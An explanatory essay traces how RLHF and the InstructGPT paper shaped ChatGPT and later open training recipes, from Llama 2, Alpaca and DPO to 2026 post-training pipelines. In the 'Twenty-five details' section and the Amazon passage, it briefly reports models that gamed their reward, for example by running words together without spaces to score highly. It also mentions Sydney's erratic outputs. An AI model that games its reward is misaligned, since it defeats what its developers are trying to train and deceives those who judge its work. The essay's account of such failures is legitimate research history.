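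Another participant accepted the guess but disputed the conclusion. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, although both also lacked RLHF. The participant took this as a sign that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. A third participant guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the terrible answers, so RLHF could matter commercially even if it hardly changed average quality.

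Part of Gwern's guess was right. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, as Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4 Powered Bing Chat Still Crazy?* notes. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing a version of GPT-4 that needed more training, and had cautioned that reducing bizarre responses would take time.

The evidence about RLHF itself conflicts. *The New Yorker* later described Microsoft using RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers. The article doesn't make clear whether this happened before the February release or afterwards, to fix problems. On 1 March 2023, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin wrote that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so at least some versions had gone through RLHF by then.

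Schulman's account weakens the argument even if Gwern was right about the training. He told Patel that OpenAI trained its first instruction-following versions of GPT-4 with everything it used for its API models, which were then its main reinforcement learning effort. Those versions were sometimes brilliant, but they also made things up and gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Unhinged outputs from an early GPT-4 are therefore not good evidence that it was trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, where it could find posts about its own strange behavior, and it tended to go wrong in long conversations. Bing Chat and ChatGPT differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of RLHF.

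### Later testimony

In 2024, Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that someone able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers. Even excellent human writing is hard for a model to imitate perfectly, because it may contain things the model could not have produced itself. Without reinforcement learning, an outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and trained it on the corrected versions. Schulman thought this could have worked but would not have been easy.

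His answer is closer to Christiano's position than to Habryka's. However, the supervised substitute he describes resembles reinforcement learning in that the model keeps learning from corrections to its current behavior. A laboratory that tried only the simplest kind of imitation would have fallen short.

Schulman also supports Christiano's view that training for conversation was a large part of ChatGPT's success. He recalled that labelers found it hard to say what a "nice or helpful" completion of a text should be, but had a clear intuition about how a helpful robot should talk. As a result, the chat models behaved more sensibly, and their answers better reflected their own limitations. He thought text-davinci-003 in a chat window would have come fairly close to ChatGPT, writing better poetry but being less reliable on facts.

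In October 2023, Christiano repeated his main claim in Patel's *Paul Christiano*, saying that RLHF was going to happen at some point and that his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". He had become somewhat less comfortable with ChatGPT, and guessed that its publicity had done more harm than good, though he was unsure. He thought that GPT-4 or its successor would probably have caused a similar stir without it. He also guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress afterwards might make up half to two-thirds of the delay.

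However, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a profile on a summary site, Schulman said that a few people with full hindsight could probably have built something at GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If so, not knowing what to build held the field back for years. Publications can supply that knowledge, so they may have helped RLHF spread. But he was talking about the whole system, including the base model, so the remark is only weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

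Both men spent years on this work at OpenAI, and neither knows first-hand what a rival lab would have done. Christiano's claim that RLHF was inevitable would, if true, reduce both his responsibility and his credit for ChatGPT. A Google manager's account of when and why the company started on RLHF would be better evidence than either man's opinion.

### What the dispute implies for the InstructGPT paper

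Christiano was defending research he did between 2017 and 2020, and Habryka was mostly criticizing the effects of ChatGPT. The InstructGPT paper came out in March 2022, after that research and before ChatGPT, and neither man estimated its effect separately.

OpenAI did not need to publish the paper to build ChatGPT, because its staff already had the models, the data and the experience. Schulman describes the chat project as a successor to WebGPT, which he had also worked on, and his team later added the data from the instruction-following models. If OpenAI had kept the InstructGPT paper secret, ChatGPT would probably have appeared at about the same time and started the same race. So even if Habryka was right about the $10 billion and the 8 to 16 weeks, those figures do not measure the paper's effect.

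In Christiano's view, the InstructGPT paper revealed little that mattered. Rivals would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable, and they could have made do with supervised training until then. The paper could still have saved them some months of experiments.

If Habryka was right, OpenAI's research program had a large effect, but it is harder to conclude that the paper did. OpenAI posted the paper on its website in late January 2022, ten months before it released ChatGPT. If no independent laboratory had built RLHF by the time ChatGPT appeared, as he claimed, then publication alone had not led rivals to adopt it, and ChatGPT's success did. If DeepMind's work shows he was wrong, then at least one rival had started before the paper came out. The paper could have mattered more if it led a company such as Google to begin unpublished work during 2022, but neither man cited evidence that this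 happened.

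## 2023 to 2026: what later reproductions and training recipes drew on

After ChatGPT's release, many groups tried to build something similar, and several published papers describing what they had copied. These papers help show what readers learned from each earlier publication. The evidence is imperfect, because the source a team cited may not be the only place it could have found the information.

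### The closest copy of InstructGPT

*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes software from Microsoft's DeepSpeed team that aims for "one-to-one correspondence" with all three steps of InstructGPT's training. With one script, a user could train a base model from Meta's OPT family with supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and PPO. On eight graphics processors, a 13 billion parameter model took 13.6 hours, nearly 11 of them for PPO.

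The software includes the pretraining mix as an option and also offers weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's parameters during training and uses that average as the final model. Yao and colleagues took both features from the InstructGPT paper and note that other recent projects often left them out.

The copy's example reward models had 350 million parameters, compared with 6 billion for InstructGPT's, and users had to find their own data because OpenAI had not released InstructGPT's. One Hugging Face user's description of a model trained with the software lists Anthropic's comparisons, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and a Stanford collection. Yao and colleagues mostly measured speed and cost, and illustrated quality with a sample conversation. Their work shows that programmers could turn the InstructGPT paper into working software, but it does not show that the resulting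 models were as good as InstructGPT.

### Llama 2's mixed sources

*Llama 2* (2023) described more fully how Meta trained a successful assistant. Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data from Google, but got better results when it set aside millions of outside examples and used 27,540 written by its contractors, about twice as many as InstructGPT had used. Meta then found that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the contractors', so it put more of its labeling effort into comparing answers.

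Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and added about 1.5 million from public sources. The public data included over a million comparisons from Stack Exchange, 166,353 from Anthropic, and OpenAI's data on summaries and WebGPT answers.

Meta's methods also came from several sources. Meta credits its reward model's loss to the InstructGPT paper, although a 2020 OpenAI paper had already used the same formula for a single pair of answers. It credits its PPO set-up to that 2020 paper. Meta followed Anthropic's work in choosing the best of several answers, and it trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness because Anthropic had found that the two conflict.

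Meta also changed several details of InstructGPT's recipe. Its labelers compared two answers instead of ranking up to nine, to cover more varied prompts. Its reward models started from versions of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge, and larger reward models were generally more accurate. Meta's published PPO objective has no pretraining mix. For most of the project, Meta fine-tuned the model on the best of its own answers, and it added PPO only near the end.

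On about 4,000 prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and rated the two equal 31.5% of the time. Meta had nearly matched ChatGPT less than eight months after OpenAI released it. Every method Meta borrowed was available outside the InstructGPT paper, although the paper may have helped persuade Meta to spend so much on comparisons.

### Copying the answers

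Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (*Alpaca*, March 2023) showed that a model like InstructGPT could be trained without reward models or labelers. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7 billion parameter LLaMA on these examples cost less than $100.

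Five of the student researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small, and Alpaca made things up more often, but it had clearly learned much of the larger model's style. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, so Taori and colleagues got some of the benefit of RLHF without doing RLHF themselves.

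Alpaca used model outputs from OpenAI's product, rather than material from an OpenAI paper. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using those outputs to develop competing models, so the obstacle for a company was legal rather than technical. Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research partly because of those terms. Douwe Kiela, a Stanford adjunct professor, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that somebody was going to be the first to tune LLaMA this way once Meta had released it.

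### Twenty-five details

Reinforcement learning itself was harder to reproduce. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 summarization work instead of InstructGPT. They write that InstructGPT's method had been hard to reproduce because small programming choices can make training unstable, answers to general instructions are hard to judge, and each run takes a long time. Summaries are short and their faults are easier to spot.

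The reproduction worked. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9 billion parameter model beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues list 25 numbered details, including these:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Use different markers for the end of an answer and for the blank padding after it | With a single marker, training ignores the end of the answer and the model may never learn to stop |
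| Turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training | PPO compares an answer's probability before and after an update, and dropout makes both numbers random |
| Start the value function as a copy of the reward model | The early updates to the language model are more accurate |
| Give a fixed score of −1 to any answer with no end marker | The reward model learned to score answers only at that marker, so its score for an unfinished answer is meaningless |
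| Rescale the rewards in each batch by their spread (optional) | The model writes shorter summaries |

Some of the 25 entries only describe the dataset or report measurements, and the 2020 paper had already explained others. But Huang and colleagues found several entries only by reading OpenAI's released code. In one case, the code showed that the paper had misstated how to set the reward model's initial values. Other entries are still guesses, such as the score of −1, which they inferred from OpenAI's 2019 work.

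Even with all this information, training could go wrong. In two runs, 1-billion-parameter models drifted 50 and 85 nats from their starting point and earned high rewards by running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 rated their summaries better than the human ones less than 20% of the time.

The InstructGPT paper came without training code, so a team that had only the paper would have had to work out many of these details itself. OpenAI's older code and people who had already done the work were better sources.

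### A thousand examples

Two projects from May 2023 questioned whether other groups needed the full method. In one, *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65 billion parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They chose 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 more, and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. They hypothesized that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style to use.

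Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts:

| Compared with | LIMA's answer was preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, and the systems were built on different base models, so the test does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The researchers had also written 230 of the test prompts. A fairer comparison was with a 65 billion parameter Alpaca, which had the same base model and 52 times as many training examples. People usually preferred LIMA. This supports the claim that a small set of carefully written examples can work better than a much larger set prepared with less care, as OpenAI's experiment with 80 written answers had suggested in 2021.

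LIMA was weaker on safety. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with a malicious purpose. Even LIMA took one detail from the InstructGPT paper, the dropout setting for supervised fine-tuning.

Later work kept the dataset small but returned to training on judgments. *ALMA* (2024) reports coming close to Meta's Llama 3 Instruct with about 5,000 example answers and 4,000 human judgments. The model then generated and judged much more data itself, and learned from that data. A small amount of human writing was enough to start the process, but training on judgments still produced the strongest results.

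### Comparisons without reinforcement learning

The other project kept the comparisons and removed the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the result that a perfectly trained RLHF model has probabilities proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), where ρ is the original model's probability for an answer, r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives

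r = β log(π/ρ) + a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt

Any tuned model π therefore implies a reward for each answer. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y₁)/ρ(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/ρ(y₂)) )

The language model can minimize this directly, without a separate reward model and without writing new answers during training. For the moon-landing request, with β = 0.1, π equals ρ for both answers before training, so the difference is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the clear answer 20 times as likely and the one with aliens half as likely, the two terms become 0.30 and −0.07, the difference is 0.37, and the loss falls to 0.53.

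Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimization (DPO) on OpenAI's 2020 summary comparisons and on Anthropic's dialogue data. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The models had no more than 6 billion parameters. The researchers could not get a public model that others had trained with PPO on Anthropic's data to do better than an untuned base model.

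Some of DPO's advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that a well-tuned PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to programming contests. The most important changes were using large batches, rescaling PPO's estimates of how much better each answer was than expected, and slowly updating the KL penalty's reference model.

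They also identified a weakness in DPO. Its loss covers only the two answers in each comparison, so a model can reduce it by making the rejected answer very unlikely and moving the probability to a third answer that nobody has judged. In their example, the original model never gives the third answer, yet a model with a perfect DPO loss can give it 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty prevents this. Huang and colleagues also found that the rewards implied by DPO predicted people's choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did.

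DPO let groups that could not get PPO to work train on preference comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, trace the method they simplified to OpenAI's 2019 paper, and they took their data from releases by OpenAI in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022.

| Project | Methods and details | Data or model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeed-Chat | All three steps and the pretraining mix, from InstructGPT | Public comparisons, according to one user |
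| Llama 2 | Loss credited to InstructGPT; PPO set-up from OpenAI's 2020 paper; choice of the best answer from Anthropic | Meta's own, plus data from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Stack Exchange |
| Alpaca | Generated instructions, from an earlier academic project | Outputs of text-davinci-003 |
| N+ reproduction | OpenAI's papers and code from 2019 and 2020 | OpenAI's summary data |
| LIMA | A dropout setting from InstructGPT | Public forums, the researchers' own writing and Super-NaturalInstructions |
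| DPO | The objective from OpenAI's 2019 paper | Comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic |

### The recipes of 2025 and 2026

Companies now use "post-training" to mean everything they do to a base model after pretraining. Meta was still collecting human comparisons in 2024. For the image-reading models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it used these comparisons to train reward models and, through DPO, the language models themselves.

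The next major change was in the source of the reward. The Tülu 3 recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarizes, has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program that checks each answer against fixed rules replaces the reward model. The program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or a reply follows a stated format, but training still needs comparisons for qualities that fixed rules can't check, such as whether a six-year-old would understand an explanation of the moon landing.

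Most of the fully documented recipes since then combine the same elements in different orders. One is *Olmo 3* (2025), which comes with its training data and intermediate models. The figures for its 7 billion parameter reasoning version come from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's eight-stage recipe in *Rufus-Air*. The other two recipes in the table come from *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

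| | Supervised fine-tuning | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, December 2025 | 2.3 million examples of reasoning from two other models | DPO on about 200,000 pairs | About 105,000 prompts, with no KL penalty |
| Rufus-Air, September 2026 | 9 million examples from 17 public datasets | RLHF, as the last stage | Mathematics and code, then use of tools |
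| Apertus 1.5, October 2026 | First stage | DPO, after reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code and exact instructions |
| K2-Horizon's largest model, November 2026 | Last stage | None in the main sequence | Five specialist models, which the team merged into one |

Olmo 3 also has versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. K2-Horizon uses preference pairs only for two of its smaller models, which tended to repeat themselves. The pairs come from the models' own repetitive outputs, not from human judgments.

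Apertus 1.5 gives a rare comparison of training stages on a test of following exact instructions. The model scored 80.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 80.0 after DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. DPO on fresh answers from the current model raised the score to 86.1, reinforcement learning alone to 85.8, and the two together to 89.6. OpenAI's 2019 experiments and Anthropic's weekly retraining had also suggested that training works better when it uses judgments of the current model's answers.

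At Amazon, Chang and colleagues put RLHF last in training because a model can exploit a learned reward more easily than a rule-based check, and a late stage gives it less time to do so. They used only the prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data and scored responses with an openly available reward model. The RLHF stage raised the model's score on a creative writing test from 38.6 to 53.0. The base model's official tuned version still scored higher, at 60.3, but the gain suggests RLHF remains useful where no program can check the answer.

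Amazon commissioned no new human writing or judgments. Many of the answers in its 17 datasets came from other models, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. Olmo 3 was also trained on outputs from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. Training on other models' answers, as Alpaca did, has become a normal part of open training recipes. It gives newcomers some of the benefit of other companies' labeling even when those companies keep their data private.

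### Which parts of the 2022 recipe survive

Two of the nine parts of InstructGPT's recipe, its scale and its proof of commercial value, were evidence, and later systems have since confirmed both. The other seven have fared differently in these open recipes.

| Part | State in 2025 and 2026 | InstructGPT's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and reward model | Survive for open-ended answers; programs now score much of the rest | No |
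| PPO with KL penalty | DPO and newer algorithms often replace PPO; DPO keeps the penalty's strength as β, while Olmo 3's reinforcement learning drops the penalty | No |
| SFT as the start | Usual, with exceptions | No |
| Management of labelers | Largely replaced by answers and judgments from models | Only the screening test |
| Breadth of tasks | Survives, and now includes using tools and searching the web | Yes, as a demonstration with RLHF |
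| Prompts from real users | Public datasets take their place | Yes |
| Pretraining mix | Not among the stages these recipes describe | Yes |

The techniques that lasted longest came from OpenAI's earlier papers. InstructGPT's own lasting contribution is its demonstration of RLHF on general requests. Later recipes made little use of its pretraining mix.

Open recipes may not be typical of how the best commercial models are trained. OpenAI and Anthropic can draw on their own customers' requests, and either might still use something like the pretraining mix without disclosing it. Even for models that anyone can download, Chang and colleagues write that developers report their recipes "thinly" and are least likely to disclose the details another team would need.
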